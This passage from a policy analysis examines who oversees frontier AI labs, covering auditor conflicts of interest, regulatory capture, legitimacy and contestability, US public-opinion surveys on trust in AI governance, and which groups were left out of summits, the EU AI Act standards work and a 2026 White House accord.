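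A regulator can use the same figures to test whether a proposed fine is large enough. Suppose it expects to discover one in ten concealed violations. If a provider counts only lost revenue, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion to make acting cheaper than keeping quiet. If the provider also counts the fall in the value of its shares, the fine would have to exceed $150 billion. No regulator is likely to impose a fine that large, so it would be safer to have someone else order the cut-off and the provider carry it out.

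The same provider may therefore be too lenient with its largest customer and, as with the banks, too strict with small ones.

### Who pays the auditor

Unlike a cloud provider, an auditor earns its money from checking, so if the lab chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. Credit rating agencies have this problem. Since the 1970s they have been paid by the borrowers whose debt they grade, not by the investors who rely on the grades. These fees supply around 80 to 95 percent of the agencies' income, according to *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017), and they contributed to inflated grades before the 2008 financial crisis.

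A wider choice of auditors would not necessarily help. Kruck points out that when the party being examined pays, competition may reward the most lenient examiner. The same could happen under the White House accord, which lets each lab pick its own evaluator.

*AI Gatekeepers*, a 2026 working paper by Langenbucher summarized on the University of Oxford's law blog, rejects making auditors strictly liable for harm they fail to prevent, which would require them to pay even if they had been careful. The paper deals with firms that help companies comply with AI laws, such as New York City's requirement for independent bias audits of hiring software. Financial auditors work to established accounting principles, but AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, and the laws are vague and still changing. The public may also think a certificate covers far more than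 the narrow question the auditor examined. Under strict liability, auditors would therefore face lawsuits they could not reasonably defend, and would protect themselves with excessive checks instead of careful work. New audit firms, meanwhile, have no reputation to lose, so they have a reason to hand out favorable certificates.

Langenbucher would rely on disclosure instead. Auditors would publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, along with a short certificate or score for each client, so outsiders could learn what a pass meant without seeing the client's secrets. Auditors would also need accreditation and have to meet independence rules modeled on those for the EU's notified bodies, which are organizations authorized to assess products. Each client would have something like an audit committee to deal with the auditor.

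The argument against strict liability is even stronger for frontier models, because there is no settled test of whether one is safe. Legislators could still punish an auditor that lies or skips the work. The independence rules may achieve less than Langenbucher hopes, since manufacturers generally choose and pay their notified bodies too. Accreditation can exclude incompetent firms and forbid some conflicts, but an accredited auditor still has an incentive to please a client that might hire it again. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on all the labs.

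### Who supplies the information

Even an auditor with no financial tie to a lab depends on it if the lab selects the documents, designs the tests and decides which models to show. The regulator should ask whether the auditor could discover something the lab wanted to hide. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by Von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes two ways companies control what a regulator knows. They can overwhelm it with complex material or give it only part of the evidence. Either would also work on an auditor.

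Independence is harder to judge when a cloud provider has invested in a lab. An ordinary provider sees little beyond its customer's bills and hours of use. The FTC staff found that partnerships could also give the cloud company a lab's intellectual property and performance data, and let the two companies place engineers in each other's firms. The provider with the largest stake in a lab may therefore also know the most about it. A regulator that insisted on a provider with no ties might get a less biased check, but from a company that could see less.

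A lab can capture a regulator directly or through an intermediary, and control of information is one means of doing so. In direct capture, the lab persuades an agency to write a weak rule or not to enforce a strong one. In indirect capture, the lab influences an auditor, who reads the rule leniently and gives the agency a clean report it cannot check. The lab then gets what it wants even if everyone at the agency is honest. *Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) traces this kind of capture to the intermediary's character, goals and origins, and stresses the importance of who selects it.

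In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) examined industry influence on American AI policy. They count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry caused it through an identifiable mechanism, and they list 15 such mechanisms. They then interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society about what capture would look like and how companies were exerting influence.

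In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts raised agenda-setting, meaning that companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, and supply the default standards and measurements. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academic research, and nine the selective release of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Influence over private bodies that do regulatory work, such as auditors, is one of the 15 mechanisms but not one of the four mentioned most often. Wei and colleagues suggest funding such bodies independently of industry.

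The interviews show which kinds of influence informed outsiders notice, but they don't measure how often each kind succeeds. Quiet influence over an auditor would be especially easy to miss. The definition is still useful because it does not treat all industry influence as capture. Meta plainly set the agenda when it drafted most of the White House accord, but whether this was capture depends on whether the public would have got something better without Meta's influence.

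Von Knebel also borrows a distinction between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation, and weak capture, where regulation still helps the public but less than it could. A lenient audit that still makes a lab fix some faults would be weak capture, and probably worth keeping while the regulator looked for a better auditor. If an audit resulted in no fixes and led hospitals to trust an unsafe model, the public would be better off without it.

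### Whether the regulator could replace it

A regulator that discovers a serious conflict of interest needs someone else to do the work. According to Kruck, taking power back from an intermediary is harder if the intermediary was already powerful at the start, if the regulator gave it a lot of authority, and if the regulator has relied on it for a long time. Each of these conditions makes the others worse, because while the intermediary does the work, the regulator neglects its own skills and everyone else gets used to treating the intermediary's judgment as authoritative.

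The rating agencies met all three conditions. Investors already trusted them as experts when American regulators began using their ratings in the 1930s, and the practice became widespread in the 1970s. By 2004, at least eight federal statutes, about 50 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws and regulations referred to ratings, for example to set how much capital a bank had to hold. The agencies then greatly underestimated the risk of products built from mortgages, which contributed to the financial crisis.

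In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which told federal agencies to replace the credit ratings in their rules within a year, but the agencies could not find good substitutes. Regulators let banks use their own internal ratings for some purposes, but the banks were then judging their own risk, and smaller banks lacked the expertise. Hardly anyone wanted a government rating agency, because it would be expensive, the government had too few experts, and politicians might interfere with the grades. By the end of 2016 the agencies had put only a minority of the act's requirements on ratings into effect. Meanwhile, revenue at Moody's, one of the three dominant rating firms, rose from $1.8 billion in 2008 to $3.5 billion in 2015.

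Kruck doubts that removing every reference to credit ratings from regulation would have made much difference. If regulation gives a rating agency ten units of power and the agency uses them over 25 years to gain a hundred more, taking back the original ten hardly weakens it. Stricter oversight may even have strengthened the agencies by confirming their official importance, and borrowers still paid the agencies for their ratings.

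AI intermediaries start out much more powerful than the rating agencies did. AWS now takes in about as much in a week as Moody's did in all of 2015. Substitutes are scarce because a few companies own most of the computing power and employ most of the experts. Kruck also expects regulators to become especially dependent on intermediaries in technical fields that change quickly. Labs that test their own models are similar to banks whose internal ratings are used in regulation.

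The comparison is less discouraging on the other two conditions. Ratings had the force of law, whereas no US federal rule requires an auditor's approval before a model is released. The federal government has also relied on these companies only since 2023, so it can still change course easily.

The source of the power differs too. A rating agency sells judgments, and regulation made those judgments more valuable. Checking customers is mostly a cost for Amazon, which would lose little if the government took the job back. The comparison therefore fits external auditors best. They have little power now, but if the law comes to require their certificates, they will be selling what Kruck, following the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, calls "regulatory licenses".

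A regulator can test its own position by working out who would take over if it dismissed the intermediary, with what data and how soon. The NSA and the Commerce Department could take over some model testing. Customer checks are harder to reassign because the data center's owner meters usage. The government could take over judging Amazon's usage records, for example, but would still need Amazon to produce them.

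It would also need more experts of its own, and the quickest way to get them is to borrow or hire them from industry. Von Knebel finds mixed evidence on the risks. Some studies suggest that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, but commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office.

### When shared interests help

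Defenders of these arrangements can reply that a company that invests in a lab has good reason to be careful. The rating agencies similarly argued that their business depended on a reputation for sound and independent grades. Kruck answers that reputation disciplines an agency only under certain conditions, including real competition, open methods and legal accountability, and that the ratings market had too little competition.

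The reply is much more convincing for security. If thieves copied Claude's weights, Amazon and Google could each lose part of an investment worth more than $100 billion, so they have strong reasons to prevent the theft even if no regulator requires it.

A company that has invested in a lab may still report the lab's faults. Amazon's researchers produced the report that led the government to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, and at the end of that month Amazon's holding in Anthropic was worth about $190 billion, according to Globes. But Amazon also develops competing models, so the episode does not show that its stake in Anthropic made it careful. Rivalry could also make a provider too harsh, and Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud companies may favor their own models.

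Shared interests are a weaker safeguard when other people bear most of the harm, or when caution costs money immediately. Boeing had strong reasons to prevent crashes, but von Knebel attributes the 737 MAX disasters partly to a system in which Boeing largely certified its own work. An AI model's owners may lose much less if the model helps a stranger attack a hospital than if somebody steals it, and delaying its release to run more tests immediately costs them revenue.

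A cloud company that owns part of a lab can therefore be a good choice to guard the lab's weights and keep its usage records. Someone with no shares in the lab should decide whether it has broken a rule and whether to cut it off.

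## Judging whether the arrangement is legitimate

An auditor has legitimacy when the people affected by its decisions have good reason to accept its authority, even when they dislike a decision. Independence makes an audit more honest, but it doesn't by itself give people that reason. For example, an auditor with no financial tie to any lab could examine a model carefully and then give the result to a board committee that never publishes it. A hospital that uses the model could neither learn what the auditor found nor object to it.

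Surveys can only measure whether people accept an authority in practice. Whether they have good reason to accept it is a question for political theory. The answers can differ, because the public may like a regulator that is accountable to nobody or resent one that follows every rule.

### Input, throughput and output

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for accepting a decision. A decision has input legitimacy if those affected had a say in it, usually by electing the people who made it, and output legitimacy if it solves a problem the public shares. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of the European Union, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process by which decisions are made. A process has it if it is open, the decision-makers give reasons, and somebody can review what they did.

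More of one kind of legitimacy can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, voters may tolerate an unelected central bank as long as inflation stays low. Schmidt argued that throughput is different, because a fair process rarely makes up for a policy that fails or that nobody wanted, while a secretive or corrupt one can discredit a policy that is otherwise popular and effective.

The legitimacy of overseeing frontier AI through companies depends heavily on results. If Anthropic's chosen partners repair the software that runs a hospital, the patients benefit even though they had no say in choosing the partners. But if the repairs come too late, Anthropic cannot defend its choice by pointing to a vote or an open procedure.

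### Contestability

A group may be too small to win a vote, or may not learn until years later that a decision will affect it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, therefore argue that people also need ways to challenge decisions after they are made. They call this contestability. Governments and labs all promise to serve the public interest but disagree about what it requires, so Cohen and Suzor want its meaning to stay open to correction. They name three requirements.

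People must be able to organize. Technology companies mostly handle complaints one person at a time, which suits a researcher who has lost an account but not an association of small hospitals that thinks a lab's criteria ignore all its members. Cohen and Suzor's example of organized pressure is robodebt, an unlawful Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. It took individual complaints, a social media campaign, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation and parliamentary inquiries to expose its faults.

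Power must also be divided among several bodies that can check one another. In late 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving clear reasons, then reversed the decision when investors and staff objected. Cohen and Suzor conclude that a body that can remove someone has little incentive to explain itself. They add that internal overseers need protection from dismissal, since Google disbanded its AI ethics board after employees challenged some of the appointments.

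Finally, challengers need information that doesn't come only from the company they are challenging. Cohen and Suzor suggest published audit reports with limited redactions, a public system for reporting incidents, and a right to request company records, like the right many countries grant to request government documents. The White House accord provides none of these, because each lab may keep its auditor's findings private.

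One objection is that any procedure for challenging decisions favors those who already have lawyers and time, which in AI policy usually means industry. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge research on online democracy projects in Madrid and Taiwan, where well-connected groups learned to exploit the rules. They reply that such groups will coordinate anyway, and that openly recognizing groups in the procedure at least makes the coordination visible. This only partly answers the objection, because a small charity that can see it is outnumbered still needs money to take part. Cohen and Suzor also accept that different decisions call for different degrees of challenge. For instance, a lab that refuses someone a hacking tool could reasonably enforce the refusal while it hears the appeal.

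### The argument that delegation damages legitimacy

Nobody elected the managers of Amazon or Anthropic, and most people affected by their decisions never authorized them to make those decisions. Lab chiefs concede part of this. According to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026), Altman told heads of government at the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian, France, that "people, democratic institutions and society as a whole", and not only the companies building the technology, must shape its future. He asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis. In a closed session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind reportedly called for a US-led coalition to shape global rules.

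The concession deserves some weight because it goes against the companies' interest in being left alone, but they gave up little by making it. A forum for discussion could not stop a release, and three months later all three companies signed an accord that left them to do most of the checking themselves.

The premise that there was no election is empirical and true. But an elected government can delegate its authority, as Congress does when it gives an agency powers by statute. Anyone can check whether such a chain of authority exists, but deciding how long it can be before consent means very little takes a value judgment. The chip-access rule has a chain, although lawyers doubt that the statute extends far enough to authorize it. Glasswing had none when Anthropic chose its first partners. A public body can also have a thin mandate. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*,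 points out that ministers set up Britain's AI Security Institute without legislation and that its mandate changed twice in 15 months.

Critics also object that those affected cannot appeal. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls it domination when one party can interfere arbitrarily in the lives of others who have no effective way to contest it. Rost applies this idea to the labs' own safety policies. Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers thought weakened several commitments, and no outside body could make the company justify the change.

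It is easy to verify whether an appeal exists, but harder to predict whether one would change many decisions. Defenders can add that a refused customer may go to another lab, but that does not help a patient whose hospital runs unrepaired software, because the patient was never the lab's customer.

The third complaint is that the criteria are secret. Whether publishing them would help attackers is an empirical question, but Anthropic publishes its rules for Red Team Access, which suggests that at least the eligibility criteria can be public. Having the government decide would not necessarily end the secrecy, since the National Security Agency's test for powerful models is classified.

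Rost argues that disclosure achieves less when the same company designs a test, runs it and interprets the result. If a lab publishes a score of 95 out of 100 on its own safety test, readers still need someone outside the lab to tell them whether the test was any good.

### The strongest case for delegation

The premise that the companies have most of the expertise is largely true today, but it need not stay true. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and Rost finds that its reviewers can still assess how most of them perform, though these systems are much simpler than a frontier model. Britain's institute tests frontier models, but only when labs choose to give it access.

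Expertise also settles fewer questions than the arrangement's defenders suggest. Engineers can measure how well a model attacks a power grid, but they are not trained to decide whether a small country's tax office should get help before a large software company. Reasonable people can disagree about that even when they accept every measurement.

Speed is another empirical premise, and the evidence is mixed. According to Rost, by early 2025, a few months before the deadline, only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both national authorities required by its AI Act. But the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic shows that a government can act quickly when it wants to. A slower review can also follow a fast decision. An official or a lab could restrict a model today, publish reasons within a week and hear an appeal within a month.

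The most persuasive defense is that citizens may care more about results than about procedure. Someone whose bank repaired its software before an attack is better off, regardless of how Anthropic chose the bank. This defense holds only if the arrangement works and citizens are willing to give up some procedure in return, which are both empirical questions. Nobody has yet measured how much of a head start Glasswing gave defenders, and the accord is too new to have results.

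*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86 percent of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This is the closest survey evidence on what citizens would give up for an outside check, but it does not quite measure that trade. Respondents may want the check because they expect it to produce safer models, in which case they are still judging by results.

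Judging the arrangement by its results also requires somebody to decide what counts as success. If a lab sets the goal, collects the figures and announces that it has met the goal, accepting the results depends on trusting the lab, which is what the results were supposed to justify.

### What the public accepts

American polls show strong support for an outside check on the labs but little agreement on who should perform it. In the largest, a YouGov survey that Anthropic (2026) commissioned, only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The result is unfavorable to labs even though a lab paid for the survey.

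Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey, taken while the government and Anthropic were fighting over Fable 5. The survey asked for people's "general view on AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies". About half wanted the government to have the final say, and Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) shows almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

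Two other polls gave different results about companies. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that slightly more voters assign a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation to the tech industry than to the federal government. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let people pick the three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, and one in five chose AI companies.

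| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Companies | Government | Independent experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, Nov.–Dec. 2025 | Whom they trust to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% (federal) | 43% |
| Fox News | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | 54% | 51% (federal) | – |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in safety disputes | 16% | 49% | – |
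| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Which three they trust most to regulate AI | 21% | 33% (a new agency) | 48% |

The Fox News result is compatible with the others, because people can hold a company responsible for a problem without trusting it to judge its own work. Fathom's *AI Governance* is harder to reconcile with them. It found that 61 percent trusted tech companies to govern AI, 46 points above Anthropic's figure, and that only 51 percent trusted federal agencies. Wording and answer options probably explain much of the gap between the two surveys, so a designer should not rely on any single poll. Independent experts came first in both, and 71 percent trusted them in Fathom's.

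Americans seem to trust the cloud providers no more than the labs. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October. In it, 71 percent did not trust big tech companies at all to do what is in society's best interest when developing data centers, and 59 percent said the same of the national government.

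Americans' doubts about their government limit what a public regulator could gain by taking over. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure appropriate use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that 31 percent of people in the United States trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with a global average of 54 percent and 81 percent in Singapore. The same public agency might therefore be accepted much more widely in Singapore than in the United States.

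Shared control may be more acceptable than either alternative. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025, asking them to choose the one option they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose one of the other answers, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those respondents may have firmly believed that none of the choices deserved trust.

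They also examined how these choices varied with the importance people gave to monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale. The model compares each option with "none of the above" and controls for age, sex, income and views on competition with China. Each extra point of importance was associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing multinational partnerships (log-odds coefficient 0.208) and about 9 percent lower odds of choosing private firms (−0.097). People who cared more about monitoring were somewhat less willing to leave powerful systems to companies. But the question was about running the systems, and someone might trust a company to run a model but not to inspect it.

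"Independent experts" is an attractive survey answer partly because it is vague. Respondents can picture a careful scientist without asking who appoints or pays that person. Under the accord, the lab chooses its auditor, and respondents might answer differently if the survey mentioned this.

Many people have also had little reason to think about the subject. When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion. A deliberative poll is meant to address this by giving participants information and time to argue before they answer. Cohen and Suzor report that companies have tried related exercises. Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, and in 2023 Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Those participants considered how the model should behave,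 not who should oversee Anthropic, and the company decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

### How six oversight arrangements compare

Rost's April 2026 study makes a wider comparison. It rates six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, the power to correct or stop an AI system, the ability of affected people to contest decisions, whether authority is held at the right level of government, and how well the arrangement survives a shock. Rost defines legitimacy more narrowly than Scharpf and Schmidt do, as whether the arrangement publicly justifies its decisions in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept.

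| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Ability to contest | Ratings of strained or failing, out of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US courts' use of software to assess offenders | Strained | Strained | 3 |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Adequate | Adequate | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | 3 |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Adequate | Strained | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Strained | 4 |
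| Labs' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | 6 |

The labs' commitments do worst, with four outright failures. These commitments include the White House promises of 2023, later promises at an international summit in Seoul, and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The medical regulator does best. It can recall a product, its advisory committees meet in public, and manufacturers must report problems to it.

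Rost acknowledges the study's limits. One person developed the framework and made all the ratings, and another analyst might disagree on borderline cases. Six arrangements are too few to establish causes. The labs' commitments cover the most capable systems and also have the weakest institutions, so it is unclear which of these explains the failures. Without the labs, the counts for the remaining AI arrangements are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which hardly form a pattern. Rost offers the results as hypotheses for other raters to test.

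At least one rating looks too generous. The question about correction is whether external mechanisms can halt an AI system, yet the labs get "strained" because they can correct their own models, which is an internal mechanism. Britain's institute gets "failing" because it cannot force a lab to do anything. Rost acknowledges that a reviewer could fairly mark the labs down to "failing" as well. Even so, a few disputed ratings would not close the wide gap between the medical regulator and the labs.

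The study predates the September 2026 accord. External auditors might improve the labs' rating for accountability, for which Rost requires information, a forum where the lab must defend its conduct, and a body that can impose consequences. An auditor gives the board some information, but the accord creates no public forum or penalty, so the improvement would probably be small.

### Six questions for three arrangements

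A designer can do a simpler version of this exercise by asking yes-or-no questions about procedure. The table applies six of them to the chip-access rule, the accord and Project Glasswing. The answers for the first two are as of early December 2026. Those for Glasswing describe it as Anthropic ran it from April until October, when the company merged it into a larger program.

| Question | Chip-access rule | White House accord | Project Glasswing |
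| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the public get a chance to comment? | Yes, but only after the rule took effect | No | No |
| Are the criteria public? | Yes: an amount of computing power and a list of countries | No: the text does not define "robust" controls | No |
| Must the decision-maker give reasons? | Yes | No | No |
| Can someone appeal? | Yes, within the bureau | No | No |
| Does a company that breaks the terms face a named penalty? | Yes: fines and criminal charges | No | No: Anthropic could drop a partner but risked no penalty itself |
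| Do outsiders have seats where decisions are made? | No | No | No |

The answer for the rule is yes on five questions, but some of those answers are weak. Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to consult the public, so the Commerce Department's bureau invited comments by choice and could skip them next time. Under the general export regulations, an appeal goes to the official who heads the bureau. The statute that contains the exemption also rules out most ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that the bureau exceeded its powers. If a cautious data center turns a customer away, the customer has no government decision to appeal.

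The accord comes closest to a yes on the last question, because independent directors are to oversee each lab's controls. These directors are outside management, but they owe their duties to the company, not to the people its models might harm. For Glasswing, the October program would change the second answer to yes for the tiers whose criteria Anthropic has published. Letting rejected applicants reapply is not an appeal, because nobody reviews the original decision.

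These questions measure throughput and a little input, but not output. The rule's high score is therefore no evidence that it makes frontier models safer, and Glasswing's zero does not diminish the value of finding the flaws its partners found. Adding up the answers also treats every question as equally important. A refused security firm would probably prefer a proper appeal to a chance to comment, while a member of the public who will never apply for access might prefer the chance to comment.

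Some of the "no" answers would be easy to change. The accord would get its first "yes" if the six companies in it made their upcoming minimum standards specific and published them.

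## Finding out who is left out

The chip-access rule, the White House accord and Project Glasswing give outsiders no part in making decisions. Those outsiders include union officials, towns next to data centers and the government of Kenya. They have so little in common that adding one representative would satisfy hardly any of them. Anyone designing a governance system needs to know who they are and what keeps each of them out.

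### Three questions about each group

The first step is to list everyone a decision affects, including people who have never asked for a say, because some will learn of the decision only when it affects them. Following a model from construction to use helps identify them. Its data center affects the neighbors' water and electricity bills. Its training uses writers' work and examples prepared by data labelers. Once a lab releases the model, employers may use it to decide whom to hire or fire. If the lab restricts it, small firms and foreign governments may have to do without it.

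The designer then asks three questions about each group:

1. Was it invited?
2. Could it afford to take part?
3. Did anything change because it took part?

The groups invited to a process are often not the same as those that can take full part in it or change its text, so attendance alone is weak evidence of influence. The organizers decide whom to invite. A group's money and staff determine whether it can follow the process for nine months and comment on every draft in time. Whether the text changes depends on who writes it, who votes on it and who could make it fail by walking out.

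A researcher can answer the first question from a guest list, and can usually answer the second by asking the group. The third is much harder because it requires comparing successive drafts, finding changes that the group wanted and others opposed, and considering whether the decision-makers would have made them anyway.

### Who got an invitation

In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 companies and related organizations, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organizations. Industry was a minority by that count, but the academic and civil-society category includes a British government research funder and the research arm of Cohere, an AI company also listed among the 40. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the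 United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The guest list includes no trade unions.

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organizations and experts complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that it had marginalized the "communities and workers most affected by AI". Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) and two digital-rights groups organized the letter (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). The signatories included Amnesty International and the AFL-CIO, the American union federation. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which were both on the summit's guest list, also signed.

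AI Now's director, Amba Kak, warned the assembled ministers and executives about the dominance of a handful of companies (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). Twelve of the civil-society guests signed a statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They wrote that the organizers had invited only a small part of civil society and that they themselves could not speak for the rest.

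The White House lunch of 29 September 2026 was much narrower. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) lists 31 people who had accepted: President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson, ten administration officials and 19 executives or investors. None of them represented a union, a rights group, a university, a town with a data center or a foreign government. Two of the 31 were women, according to *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* in The New Indian Express. The seating chart had 34 places, so the list may be missing a few guests.

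### Who could afford to take part

The best evidence on cost comes from the European Union. Its AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in courts and workplaces, and leaves private standards bodies to work out the details. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law. A separate code covers general-purpose models, but several of the same companies have tried to influence both the standards and the code.

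The standards committee, called JTC 21, does not publish its membership. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who claimed to be involved or whom others described as members. It found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
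| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The European Commission put the true number of experts at more than 200. The campaigners saw no reason to suspect bias in their sample, but their LinkedIn search may have overcounted consultants, who use the site to find clients. The Commission still agreed that industry had a majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society was better represented than in work on other safety rules.

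To join, an organization usually pays a fee to its national standards body, and its experts pay for their own travel. A multinational can join in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. EU law provides funding for four organizations that represent workers, consumers, small businesses and environmental interests, but gives them no vote. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called keeping up with the work "a full-time job". An expert from another nonprofit waited nine months to see the documents.

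National delegations do vote, but civil society is even scarcer on the committees behind them, with two of the 89 members in Britain and about 4 percent in France. Membership figures may also overstate how many people have influence. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards.

The committee's rules forbid participants from revealing who else attends, which makes it harder to find allies outside the meetings. All the projects are confidential (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). After a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission keeps this work transparent and accountable.

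Money would remove some of these barriers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a British study based on a small number of interviews, suggests funding more kinds of organizations, paying individual experts and setting up a central hub to help them. But the institute doubts that wider participation would settle the political questions the AI Act left open, such as how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Engineers and campaigners would still be answering questions that the institute thinks public institutions should decide.

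### Whether anything changed

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models shows that a group can take part at length with little visible effect. The voluntary code helps companies comply with the AI Act. Thirteen experts began drafting it in September 2024, with feedback from some 1,000 participants, according to Euronews (2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Companies that build the models attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organizations had no access to these workshops and, according to the investigators' sources, never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they could not unmute themselves. They submitted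 questions through an app and voted for their favorites, and officials normally considered the top ten. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained of the opposite problem, that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. The other participants did outnumber the developers, but the developers had more chances to talk to the people writing the text.

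The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that companies must assess to a list of optional ones. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this in identical wording. The draft also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. These changes fit what the companies wanted, but the workshops may not have caused them. The Commission was already trying to reduce regulation, and Vice President JD Vance had warned in February 2025 that European rules could "kill" the technology.

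The companies could also refuse to sign. One civil-society participant said that without their signatures the code would be "a joke". Officials therefore had a reason to listen to Google that they didn't have for a rights group, regardless of how many meetings each attended. Google did sign. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version.

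Still, civil society took part in the drafting, which the AI Act did not require. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some groups praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical demands a barrier. One participant feared that the minimum requirements would fall further if civil society left. Comparing drafts cannot test this, because the drafts would not show any weakening that campaigners prevented.

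The Paris AI summit of February 2025 also drew many outsiders. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, report that two public consultations received more than 11,000 contributions and that nearly 300 academics, experts and activists attended a symposium before the summit. Both writers advise a university center that helped organize these efforts. They identify no government commitments that resulted from them. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration.

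By contrast, communities near data centers had no seat at the White House lunch, yet Trump said afterwards that the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Local opposition had become a midterm election issue, so the executives had reason to respond to people who weren't there. But nobody at the lunch could say whether those people would prefer money for a school or no data center.

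### The main groups

The table applies the three questions to the groups most often left out. "Unclear" means no available evidence links a change to the group's participation.

| Group | Main objection | Invited? | Could it afford to take part? | Did anything change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil-society and rights organizations | Rules neglect present harms and let companies judge themselves | Bletchley and EU: yes. White House: no | Barely, often with one or two staff | Unclear |
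| Workers | Employers use AI to hire and fire people who have no say in it | EU standards: yes. Bletchley and White House: no | With EU funding, but without a vote | Unclear |
| Communities near data centers | Higher electricity bills and strain on water and land | White House: no | They had no process to join | Yes, a promise of money or cheaper energy |
| Small and open-source developers | Rules favor large labs and may restrict open models | Bletchley: some | In fewer countries than a multinational | Unclear |
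| Independent researchers | Companies control access to models and data | Bletchley and EU: yes. White House: no | Some, at a high cost in time | Unclear |
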